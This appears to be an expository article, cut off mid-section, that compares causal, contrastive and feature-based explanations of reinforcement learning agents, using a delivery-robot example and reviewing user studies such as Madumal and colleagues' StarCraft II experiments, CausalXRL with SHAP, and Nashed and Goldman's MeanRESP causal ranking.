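# Comparing causal, contrastive and feature-based explanations of sequential decision-making agents

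## Sequential decisions and three ways to explain them

A sequential decision-making agent is a program or machine that chooses a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Chess engines, warehouse robots and driving systems are examples. Developers train many of these agents through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and often store the result in a neural network. People can't tell from the network's numbers why the agent chose an action, so research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to find the reasons. Some methods highlight the inputs that mattered, some trace causes and effects, and some compare the action with one the agent did not take.

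Whether one of these formats serves people better than another has to be tested, and there is less evidence than the number of methods suggests. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed 238 papers published up to 2024. Only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 included a study with human users.

### The Markov decision process

Most of this work models the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, usually written as a list of features such as position and battery level. Its actions are the moves the agent can make. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the points the agent collects for that action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement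 Learning* (2026) puts at the centre of the model, that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and the action chosen in it. If it still matters that the agent picked up a key ten steps ago, the state has to include that fact.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Researchers judge a policy by its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less:

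G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from s if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with correct values for the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q in each state.

Reinforcement learning estimates such values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent acts, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects its old estimate:

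Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the one that the latest step supports, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. Over many runs, a reward at the end of a task gradually affects the estimates for the earlier choices that led to it.

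### A robot with three units of battery

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a depot with 3 units of battery and uses one unit per step. The direct route to its goal takes 5 steps. Another route reaches a charger after 2 steps and the goal 6 steps later, and the charger fills the battery with more than enough for those 6 steps. The robot earns 10 points for delivery, loses 1 for each step, and loses 10 if its battery runs out, which ends the run. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

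| Route | Steps | Delivery | Running out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the charger | −8 | +10 | 0 | 2 |
| Direct, with 3 units | −3 | 0 | −10 | −13 |
| Direct, with 5 or more units | −5 | +10 | 0 | 5 |

One step from the goal, the robot's expected score is 10 − 1 = 9 points. Each additional step lowers it by a point, so it is 2 at the depot, which is eight steps from the goal via the charger. On the direct route, the robot loses a point for each of three steps, then stops and incurs the penalty. Turning round does not help, because after one step it has 2 units left and the charger is 3 steps behind it. A robot with correct values therefore heads for the charger. With 5 units or more, it would take the direct route. With 4 units, the direct route is worth −14, one point worse than with 3, because the robot takes one more step before it stops.

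The agent loses 1 point on the first step of either route, so the immediate reward doesn't favor either one. The difference appears at the third step, where the direct route incurs its penalty, and at the eighth, where the charger route earns its delivery reward. A program that classifies photographs has no later steps to consider. It takes one input and gives one output, so an explanation can be limited to the features of that input and the workings of the model. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the causes of an agent's action may lie in its past or its future, and may include its goals or its preference between conflicting objectives. In their example, an agent in a grid moves right because it picked up a blue key earlier and now needs the blue lock. It may also cross dangerous ice on the way, and to understand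 why, an observer has to know that the agent's objectives put speed above safety.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) turns this into a requirement that an explanation of an action give the outcomes expected at each later time step. For the robot, such an explanation could list the probability that the battery is empty after each step. This probability is 0 after one and two steps on the direct route and 1 after three, while on the charger route it stays at 0.

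### One turn, three explanations

A feature-based explanation names or highlights the parts of the current state that most affected the action. For the robot's turn towards the charger it might read:

> The battery level (3 units) and the distance to the goal (5 steps) had the most effect on this action. The parcel's weight had no effect.

A method can reach this result by altering one feature at a time and checking whether the action changes. Raising the battery to 5 changes the action, and so does cutting the distance to 3. When the state is an image, the explanation is usually a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the choice. Saulières describes several ways to compute one, including blurring or masking parts of the image and tracing the network's output back to the pixels. None of this explains why a low battery should send a robot away from its goal.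 Gajcin and Dusparic similarly criticize saliency maps for relating an action to the present state and leaving out plans, goals and outside events.

In a causal explanation, an explicit model of what causes what determines the content:

> Going to the charger refills the battery, which lets the robot cover the remaining six steps and complete the delivery.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) produce such explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* by following a graph of causes from the action to the rewards it can lead to. A full causal chain can overwhelm the reader, so they keep only its two ends. The robot's explanation would be "it went to the charger to refill the battery, in order to deliver the parcel".

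A contrastive explanation says why the agent did one thing rather than a stated or implied alternative, the foil:

> The robot went to the charger rather than straight to the goal because the direct route takes 5 steps and the battery lasts for 3. On the direct route, it would have stopped two steps short of the goal and lost 13 points instead of gaining 2.

Contrastive explanation comes from philosophy and social science. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates it with a program that labels a picture as a crow. An explanation of why it is a crow might list its beak, feathers, wings and colour. If the question is why it is a crow rather than a magpie, the explanation can leave out the beak and feathers, which magpies also have, and mention the missing white patches. Miller takes this rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that the answer must cite a causal difference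 between what happened and what did not.

The answer depends on the foil. If someone asks why the robot went by the charger rather than refuse the job, the answer is that delivery earns 10 points and the eight steps lose only 8. It need not mention the low battery at the start. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) therefore uses the foil to filter a complete explanation of an agent that runs on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). People often leave the foil unstated, in which case the method keeps every factor relevant to at least one possible foil, so the answer is longer.

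### Why the formats overlap

The three names describe different aspects of an explanation. "Feature-based" refers to its content, "causal" to how a method selected that content, and "contrastive" to the question it answers. For example, the sentence "the robot took the charger route rather than the direct one because the battery held only 3 units" names a state feature, answers a contrastive question, and could well come from a causal model.

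Published methods mix the formats in this way. Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, represent the computation behind a policy as a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. They then search the model for the variables that caused an action. These may be state features, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of later states, depending on which variables the search covers. An answer made up of state features would look like a feature-based explanation. The event to be explained can also be "the policy picks a in this state, and does not pick a′", which includes a contrast before the causal search begins.

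Contrastive methods in turn borrow from causal ones. Miller defines contrastive explanation using structural causal models, and Madumal and colleagues answer "why not?" questions by comparing the causal chain of the actual action with that of the alternative. When an experiment finds that causal explanations beat feature-based ones, readers therefore need to check what the participants saw, because the explanations may have differed in content, in the presence of a foil, or in both.

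### Another action or another situation

A contrastive explanation of the robot's choice keeps the battery at 3 units and considers a different action. A counterfactual state is a changed version of the current state in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, with 5 units, the robot would have gone direct. Methods that use counterfactual states look for one close to the real state. Four units is closer than 5, but it isn't a counterfactual state because the robot would still have gone to the charger.

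Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, distinguish counterfactual explanations, which consider alternative causes, from contrastive explanations, which consider an alternative outcome. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, makes the same distinction. Usage is looser in practice. Saulières presents counterfactual states as answers to the question "why a rather than a′?", so the answer to a contrastive question may be either a comparison of two outcomes or a changed situation. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses "counterfactual explanation" in another sense, to mean an alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions and would have ended better.

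Counterfactual states also raise a difficulty that single classifications do not. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that two states can have similar features and still be far apart in execution. A robot at the depot with 3 units of charge differs by only two units from one there with 5, but the only way from one state to the other is a four-step trip to the charger and back. Progress has also been slow. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), applications in reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

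### One action or a whole policy

Every explanation of the robot so far has been local, because each concerns one action in one state. A global explanation covers the policy. For a robot at the depot, it could be a short rule: go direct with 5 or more units, and go by the charger with 2 to 4.

A whole policy can also be explained by contrast, with another policy as the foil. Narayanan and colleagues define a complete explanation as a readable function that returns the agent's action π(s) for every state. Their contrastive version returns π(s) only where it differs from the action of a policy the observer already knows, and "same as contrast" everywhere else. For someone who knows an older robot that always goes direct, the new one can be described as "the same, except that it goes by the charger with 2 to 4 units". The more the two policies agree, the shorter the explanation, but the observer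 has to remember the old policy.

Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that the field still lacks a way to ask about a behaviour, a pattern that recurs over many runs. They imagine a music recommender that plays the same song for a tenth of all queries. Each single play is unremarkable, and an explanation of the entire policy would make the fault hard to notice. They propose defining a behaviour as a function that gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows the pattern, and then explaining that number.

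### What studies measure

Action prediction, in which observers say what the agent will do next, is one of a handful of outcome measures researchers use when they test explanations on people. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a set-up in which the observer gets a state s and an explanation of the policy, and has to pick the action π(s) from a list. For the delivery robot, a researcher might set the battery to 4 and ask which way it will turn. With two routes, a blind guess is right half the time. Some studies, including that of Madumal and colleagues, call this test "task prediction".

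Goal identification tests whether an observer can use an explanation to tell which goal an agent was trained to pursue. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposed the test because training aims at cumulative reward over a whole run, which a single next action may not reveal. The researcher trains several agents in one environment, each with its own reward function, then shows the observer an explanation from one of them and a list of the possible goals. In the robot example, a second robot rewarded only for time spent at the charger would make the same first turn, so an observer could predict that turn perfectly and still misidentify the robot's goal.

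Other measures record opinions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. In its questionnaire, people rate, for instance, whether an explanation seems complete and has enough detail. The paper distinguishes this feeling from the user's actual understanding, or mental model, which researchers have to test in other ways. Trust usually means a user's attitude towards the system, although *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) notes that researchers can also infer it from how people use the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it. Preference is simpler, since participants see two or more explanations and say which they would rather have.

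Studies also differ in how they assign explanations to participants. Madumal and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each of 120 participants saw one type of explanation and the researchers compared the groups. Towers and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which each of 100 participants saw all four explanation methods.

Narayanan and colleagues chose the within-subjects design to reduce variance. A quick reader is quick with both formats, so comparing each person with themselves removes much of the difference between people. The drawback is that participants learn as they go. Anyone who has read that the robot needs 5 units for the direct route will remember that number in the next block of questions, whatever its format. To limit this, Narayanan and colleagues never showed a participant the same policy twice, and Towers and colleagues gave each participant the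 explanation types in a random order.

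## Predicting the next action: causal chains against relevant variables

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and attack an opponent's base. In 2020, Madumal and colleagues used a simplified version to test whether causal explanations help people predict an agent's next action. Two groups of participants received causal explanations, one more detailed than the other, a third received short sentences about relevant variables, and a fourth watched the game with no explanation. The group with the less detailed causal explanations predicted best. How to interpret this result depends on how the method builds an explanation and on what the other groups received.

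### Structural causal models

Some variables in a structural causal model, called exogenous, take their values from outside it. Every other variable is endogenous, which means that an equation computes its value from the rest. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Rain is exogenous, because nothing in the model determines the weather. Whether the user has coffee is endogenous:

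user has coffee = robot has coffee AND robot is at the user's location

We can use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. If we set "robot has coffee" to false and recompute whatever depends on it, the user has no coffee. In this framework, which Halpern and Pearl set out in 2005, some values are an actual cause of an event if there is a situation in which those values are different and the event does not occur. An explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know, so a user who can see the robot at the desk only needs to be told that it has coffee.

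### Putting actions on the arrows

People usually draw such a model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Madumal and colleagues label every arrow with one of the agent's actions and call the result an action influence model. Their StarCraft agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. Nine variables describe its situation, including how many workers, depots, barracks and units it has and how many enemy units and buildings it has destroyed.

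The arrows from depots and barracks to the number of units carry the label "train", because depots and barracks only affect that number when the agent trains someone. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that can change it:

- If the agent builds a depot: depots = F(workers)
- If the agent trains a unit: units = F(depots, barracks)

Variables with no outgoing arrows count as rewards. In this game they are the destroyed units and the destroyed buildings.

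The researchers drew the arrows by hand and left only the equations to be learned. While the agent trains, a program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. It then draws records at random and uses regression to fit the equation for the recorded action. A record of building a depot updates only the depot equation. For StarCraft II, they assumed that all relationships were linear. They did not try to learn everything about how the game works, reasoning that rough equations can be good enough to explain a particular choice.

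### Why a depot and not a barracks

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the method starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards. The chain is

supply depots → units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

A minimally complete explanation keeps the variable that the action changes, the variable just before the rewards, and the rewards. The first gives the immediate reason for the action. The last variable and the rewards give its purpose, which psychologists had found to be the most important part when people explain actions. The depot chain has no variables in between, so its explanation keeps the whole chain.

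Madumal and colleagues also work through the question "why not build a barracks?". At that moment the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The method uses the equations to compute the values under which a barracks would have been the right choice, which are the same except that there are 3 depots instead of 1. It then removes the values that match, leaving only the number of depots. The participant reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

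The sentence leaves out some of what the method computed. An observer doesn't learn from it that the agent has one depot and is aiming for three, or that it would turn to barracks once it had them, although that would help predict its next move. The method selected the sentence's content by contrast, but the sentence doesn't mention barracks and reads like a plain answer to "why a depot?".

### 120 people and eight predictions

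Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and put 30 in each of the four groups. All of them first learned to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five clips of about 15 seconds each. After each clip, they could ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent did something or why it didn't do something else. The causal groups got a sentence and a picture of the relevant part of the graph. In the detailed version, the graph also contained the smaller actions that make up each of the four main actions.

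Participants then watched eight new clips without explanations. After each one, they picked the agent's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. In four clips, a chain from the earlier clips could explain the behaviour, though the numbers differed. The other four required combining chains, and participants did slightly worse on those.

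| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.2 |

Almost nobody answered "I don't know", since the means hardly changed when the researchers rescored the test with no points for that answer. The two lowest means are therefore not a sign of ignorance, even though someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 8. The right-hand column is calculated from the rescored means. People did better than the 2.7 correct predictions expected from guessing among three actions, so they learned something about the agent just from watching it.

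The researchers compared every pair of groups with a test that corrects for the number of comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. A difference is usually called significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal − no explanation | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
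| Causal − relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal − no explanation | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal − relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal − detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables − no explanation | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

In the running text of the paper, the two significant p-values are the wrong way round. With groups of equal size the larger difference has to have the smaller p-value, so the table must be right. (Its differences also imply a causal mean of 10.93, not 10.90.)

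The causal group answered about one more question correctly out of eight than the relevant-variable group, with a wide interval of 0.05 to almost two questions. The simpler causal format beat both baselines. The detailed format wasn't significantly better than either baseline, but it also wasn't significantly worse than the simpler format, so the results don't show that the extra detail did harm.

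The bottom row shows no sign that the relevant-variable sentences helped participants predict the agent's next action. The causal explanations therefore beat a baseline that may have been no better than giving no explanation.

The causal group also rated its explanations higher than the relevant-variable group did for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, by 0.74 to 1.01 points on a five-point scale. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the explanations helped them understand the agent, which is odd given the prediction scores. On all four questions, the causal group gave the highest average ratings and the relevant-variable group gave the lowest, slightly below the group that received no explanation.

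Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that people may need to interact with an agent for longer before an explanation affects their trust, or that this agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player.

### What the relevant-variable group read

The baseline goes back to a method for explaining recommendations, such as which courses a student should take next. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by how often it is likely to lead to situations that carry a reward. They call the expected number of visits to a situation its occupancy frequency, λ. The value of a policy is the sum, over all situations, of this frequency times the reward:

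V = Σ λ(s) · reward(s)

Each term in the sum can become a sentence. Template 1 states that an action is likely to lead to a certain situation about λ times, and that this frequency is higher (or lower) than for any other action. Template 2 states that the frequency is as high (or low) as for any other action, and template 3 gives only the frequency.

One such sentence doesn't necessarily justify an action, because the action most likely to reach a well-rewarded situation may still be a bad choice given what else it leads to. Khan and colleagues look for the smallest set of sentences that proves the action is best, even if every term they leave out had the lowest possible reward. For the delivery robot with 3 units of battery, one sentence is enough. The battery has charge left on all 8 steps if the robot goes by the charger, but on only 2 if it takes the direct route. Even if the delivery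 earned nothing, the charger route would score −8, which is better than the direct route's −13.

The StarCraft baseline used little of Khan and colleagues' method. Madumal and colleagues say that they used template 1, and give the example "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". This leaves out the frequency, the comparison with other actions, and the set of sentences that proves the choice was right. The term "relevant variable" comes from an older method by Elizalde and colleagues, which names the one variable that an action affects most. Khan and colleagues presented their method as an advance on it because they considered more than one variable and more than one step. The explanations that participants read seem closer to the older method.

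It is also unclear whether this group could get an answer to "why not?". The full 2009 method can give one. When it was tested on 37 students, they kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. The system was then extended to fill in the same sentences for the other action, so that people could compare the two. Madumal and colleagues do not describe what the relevant-variable group saw after a "why not" question, and the sentence they quote has no place for a second action. Both groups could ask "why not" questions, but possibly only the causal group got answers.

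A bigger problem is that every causal explanation ended with the agent's goal, while a relevant-variable explanation gave only the first effect in the causal chain. An example might be that building a supply depot is likely to increase the number of supply depots, which anyone watching the clip can see. Such an explanation also isn't feature-based in the usual sense, because it names something the action will change, not something that led to the action.

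So the study compared a chain that reaches the agent's goal with the beginning of the same chain. Its result is good evidence that people predict an agent better when they know what its actions are for, but it can't separate the effect of the causal model from the effect of the goal. For that, the study would have needed a group that read only "the agent wants to destroy more units and buildings".

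### Explaining the game or explaining the agent

The equations in an action influence model describe how StarCraft works, not how the agent makes decisions. In their paper on distal explanations, Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier method gives reasons in favour of an action, which need not be the agent's own reasons for choosing it. For a competent agent, the two will often coincide. But if a badly trained agent kept building depots it had no use for, the model would still produce a plausible causal chain from depots to destroyed enemies, giving the observer a good reason for building depots that was not the agent's own.

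To predict the agent's next action, the researchers used the equations to compute the next value of each variable, picked the variable with the largest gap between that value and the current one, and chose the action linked to it. They assumed that the agent would act on the variable that needed the most correction. In the distal paper, they instead used a decision tree trained to copy the agent's recorded choices. They allowed it only as many end points as there are actions, so that people could still read it. The table shows the percentage of actions that each approach predicted correctly, with the best of three regression methods used for the equations.

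| Task | Causal equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi (carrying passengers on a grid) | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker (walking on two legs) | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The equations did well on the task used in the human study but much worse on most of the others. The causal model can't accurately represent the continuous actions in the walking task. The tree did better on every task, as expected of a model trained on the agent's own choices.

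*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent survey that includes experiments, also models the environment rather than the agent. It learns equations for the next state and measures how strongly each variable in that state responds to each variable in the current one. For CartPole, the predicted and actual next states correlate at 0.9997, but this accuracy doesn't explain why the agent pushed left. Across similar states, the explanations vary 82% less on average than random ones do, which is a weak test because random explanations vary by design.

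### A second experiment by the same researchers

The distal method combines the tree with the causal graph. The tree supplies the variables that separate one choice from another, and the graph removes those that are not on the action's causal chain. In one StarCraft example, the tree alone gives two reasons for building a depot: the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks. Barracks are not on the depot's causal chain, so the final explanation drops them, keeps the 4 units and adds the goal.

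A causal chain can also include a later action that the current one makes possible. Madumal and colleagues got this idea by asking 30 people to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words. In the 240 explanations they collected, future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the state. For example, people wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. The researchers call these later actions "distal" and use a neural network to predict them from the agent's previous steps.

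They then ran a new experiment with 90 people and three scenarios built in StarCraft II: attacking an enemy base, rescuing a missing unit, and a building task that the participant and the agent had to complete together. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and made four predictions per scenario. Every combination of scenario and explanation had 30 participants. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

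| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Joint building task | 46 | 50 | 81 |

The left and middle columns show a repeat, with new participants, of the earlier comparison between causal explanations and none. Participants given causal explanations did better in all three scenarios, but the difference was significant only for the attack (p = 0.019), the scenario closest to the original study. That test seems to have treated the 120 predictions in each cell as independent, although 30 people made four each. A t-test on the same comparison gave p = 0.056. (The paper also gives two different figures for the causal group in this scenario, 53% and 50%.) These results weakly support the 2020 finding, and they come from the same researchers who first reported it. They don't test causal explanations against relevant variables,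 because the new study left out that baseline.

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but they did significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint task, where the gap was 31 percentage points. Madumal and colleagues write that more work is needed to find out why. One possible reason is that participants in this task had to say what they would do next to help the agent, and an explanation that names the upcoming action gives them most of the answer.

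### A graph learned from recorded games

Both of these methods need someone to draw the causal graph. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns it from recordings of the agent. It also removes the actions from the arrows. Its test game is MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, in which a player commands many units at once. Attacking units in that game can only attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy base would always be present, and an observer would learn little from it.

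Experts first choose the variables. In MicroRTS these are counts, such as the number of blue workers or red barracks, where blue is the agent's side. The program replays recorded games and stores the counts whenever one of them changes. For every ordered pair of variables, it then fits a model f that predicts the change in one from the value of the other and from all the remaining variables. The model adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible estimates. To find the effect of, say, blue barracks on blue ranged units (soldiers that shoot from a distance), the program compares two predictions that differ only in the number of barracks:

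effect = f(barracks = 1, everything else) − f(barracks = 0, everything else)

The counts are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates lie on the same side of zero. Applying this to all recordings gives a global graph of the agent's strategy, and applying it to one moment in a game gives a local graph whose arrows show the size of each effect. One local graph has a chain from blue barracks to blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units, and in that game a ranged unit from the new barracks did destroy a red heavy unit.

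The arrows are causal only if no unrecorded variable affects both ends, and Zhang and colleagues assume that none does. They include elapsed time as a variable because two things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could otherwise appear to cause each other. When they raised the threshold from a 95% to a 99% interval, three arrows disappeared from the global graph. Two of these formed a loop between blue's heavy and ranged units, and the paper uses that pair in a local graph to illustrate a trade-off in what the agent builds. One of the experts who tried the system initially found the loop hard to understand.

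Zhang and colleagues checked fidelity by using the local graphs to predict the agent's actions. In a smaller version of MicroRTS, the graphs' predictions were right 86.0% of the time, against 80.3% for a decision tree and 75.3% for a linear model. In CartPole, the decision tree was more accurate than the graphs, at 94.1% against 91.4%. The test included only moments when the graph had an arrow leading to the action, so it left out cases where the method gives no explanation. The researchers did not compare their method with action influence models because they regard the two as explaining different things.

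### SHAP values

For their test with people, Zhang and colleagues chose a different baseline, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides a model's output among its input features. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. SHAP changes the features one at a time from reference values to their actual values and credits each with the resulting change in output. Since the credit can depend on the order, a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders.

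In the delivery robot example, the output is 1 if the robot heads for the charger and 0 if it goes direct. The reference situation is a battery of 5 units and a distance of 3 steps, and the actual one is 3 units and 5 steps. Changing only the battery leaves the output at 0, because 3 units cover 3 steps. Changing only the distance also leaves it at 0. The output becomes 1 only when both have changed, so whichever changes later accounts for the whole increase. Each changes later in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.5. The parcel's weight never affects the output, so its value is 0. The values add up to 1, the difference between the actual output and the reference output. In practice, programs average over many reference situations.

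SHAP values are purely feature-based explanations because they show how much each part of the current state contributed to a choice and contain no information about what the choice will lead to. In principle, this makes the CausalXRL experiment a better comparison of causal and feature-based explanations than the StarCraft study.

### Eight experts

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight strategy game players, each with more than seven years of practice. After a lesson on the rules and on causality, the players looked at a moment in a MicroRTS game and predicted what would happen a few steps later. The study used a crossover design, so every player answered some questions while able to inspect the local causal graph and different questions with SHAP values. The players gave 8 of 8 correct answers with the causal graph and 4 of 8 with SHAP values.

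The researchers call this exploratory and say the study was too small for statistical comparison. If each player answered one question per condition, at most four players did better with the graph and the rest did equally well in both conditions. A sign test on four such players gives p = 0.125.

The conditions also differed in more than the explanation, because only players in the SHAP condition could browse earlier states of the game. This could have helped them, or it could have taken up their time and attention. It is unclear whether they all saw SHAP values. According to the main text, this control condition included the values, but according to the appendix, its players had only the current and earlier states. One expert compared the graph favourably with "what SHAP provides", so at least some of these players probably saw the values.

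The questions suited the causal graph. One was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A graph with arrows leading out of "red heavy" nearly shows the answer, which SHAP values for the agent's current choice cannot do. Another was how the agent would counter the enemy's heavy units. Most of the eight answer options were plans such as "build a barracks, then build more ranged units", which are causal chains in the same format as the graph. Players with the graph had to find the matching chain, while those with SHAP values had to work out the plan from their knowledge of the game.

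The experts also rated the causal graphs, mostly above 4 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. The local graphs scored highest on consistency with the agent's strategy (4.75), and the global graph scored lowest on having enough information (3.75). The experts did not rate the SHAP values on the same questions, so the ratings can't show which kind of explanation they preferred.

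## Ranking explanations of the same driving decision

In the StarCraft study, one group read a causal chain and another read little more than its first link, so the groups differed in how much they learned as well as in the format. In 2022, Nashed and Goldman separated these differences better. People watched a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of the same manoeuvre, all written in one sentence form. For three kinds of information, the explanations included one sentence from a causal method and one from an older, simpler rule. The causal sentence ranked higher each time. But a sentence from one of the simple rules also ranked above two of the causal ones, so the kind of information mattered too.

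### A model of the agent's own calculation

An action influence model describes how the game works. Nashed and Goldman model the calculation that produces the policy, so the causes they find are causes of the agent's choice and not just good reasons for it. An agent that plans with a known Markov decision process computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

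The maximum is over the available actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. In the causal graph, every reward, transition probability and value is a variable. Arrows lead from rewards and probabilities to the values of states, from the values of later states to those of earlier ones, and finally to true-or-false variables such as "the policy picks a in state s". Influence therefore runs backwards in time. The discount factor γ is exogenous because the calculation needs it but nobody would want it in an explanation.

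If the task has a maximum number of steps, the variables in the graph fall into layers, with arrows only from one layer to the next, and an algorithm can find causes exactly by searching the layers. Without such a limit, Nashed and Goldman cut the graph off after a chosen number of steps and remove the arrows that form loops, so the result is approximate.

A smaller graph covers the features of the current state, called state factors. These factors determine the state, which determines the action. The policy stays fixed in this graph, so changing the delivery robot's battery level shows what the robot would do under its existing policy, whereas changing a reward makes it work out a new one.

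### When is something a cause?

The test comes from Halpern and Pearl. Suppose the event is that the robot heads for the charger. Its battery level is a weak cause of this if three conditions hold:

1. The battery has its actual level, and the robot does head for the charger.
2. At some other level, the robot would do something else. The test may also change other variables, called the witness set, to bring this out.
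3. With the battery back at its actual level, the robot heads for the charger again, even if some or all of the witness variables keep their changed values.

The battery is a weak cause without any witness variables, because the robot takes the direct route at 5 units. The battery and the weather together are also a weak cause, since changing both can change the route. Halpern and Pearl exclude unnecessary variables by defining an actual cause as a weak cause from which nothing can be removed. The battery alone is therefore an actual cause, but the pair is not, because the weather can be removed.

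The robot's rewards show what the witness set is for. Setting the delivery reward, the penalty for an empty battery or both to zero, and recomputing the scores of the two routes with 3 units of battery, gives:

| Delivery | Running out | By the charger | Direct | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 2 | −13 | Charger |
| +10 | 0 | 2 | −3 | Charger |
| 0 | −10 | −8 | −13 | Charger |
| 0 | 0 | −8 | −3 | Direct |

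The penalty is a cause of the robot's decision even though removing it alone changes nothing, since the delivery reward is enough to send the robot to the charger. If the delivery reward is taken as a witness variable and set to zero, the robot goes to the charger when there is a penalty and goes direct when there is none. By the same reasoning, the delivery reward is also a cause.

A cause that acts only together with other variables seems less important than one that acts alone. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define a responsibility score. The score is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the smallest witness set, so the battery scores 1 and the penalty scores ½.

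### The MeanRESP score

MeanRESP, the algorithm Nashed and Goldman use to rank causes, also takes into account how many of a variable's possible values would change the action. It begins without witness variables and allows more of them until the score rises above zero:

score = σ / (t × (1 + β))

Here β is the number of witness variables, and t is the number of ways the algorithm has set them. For each setting that meets the third condition, the algorithm calculates the share of the tested variable's possible values that change the action. The sum of these shares is σ.

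Suppose the robot's battery can hold 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 units and now holds 3. The robot would go direct with 5 or 6 units and by the charger with the rest, so two of the five values change the action. There are no witness variables, so β is 0 and t is 1:

score = (2/5) / (1 × 1) = 0.4

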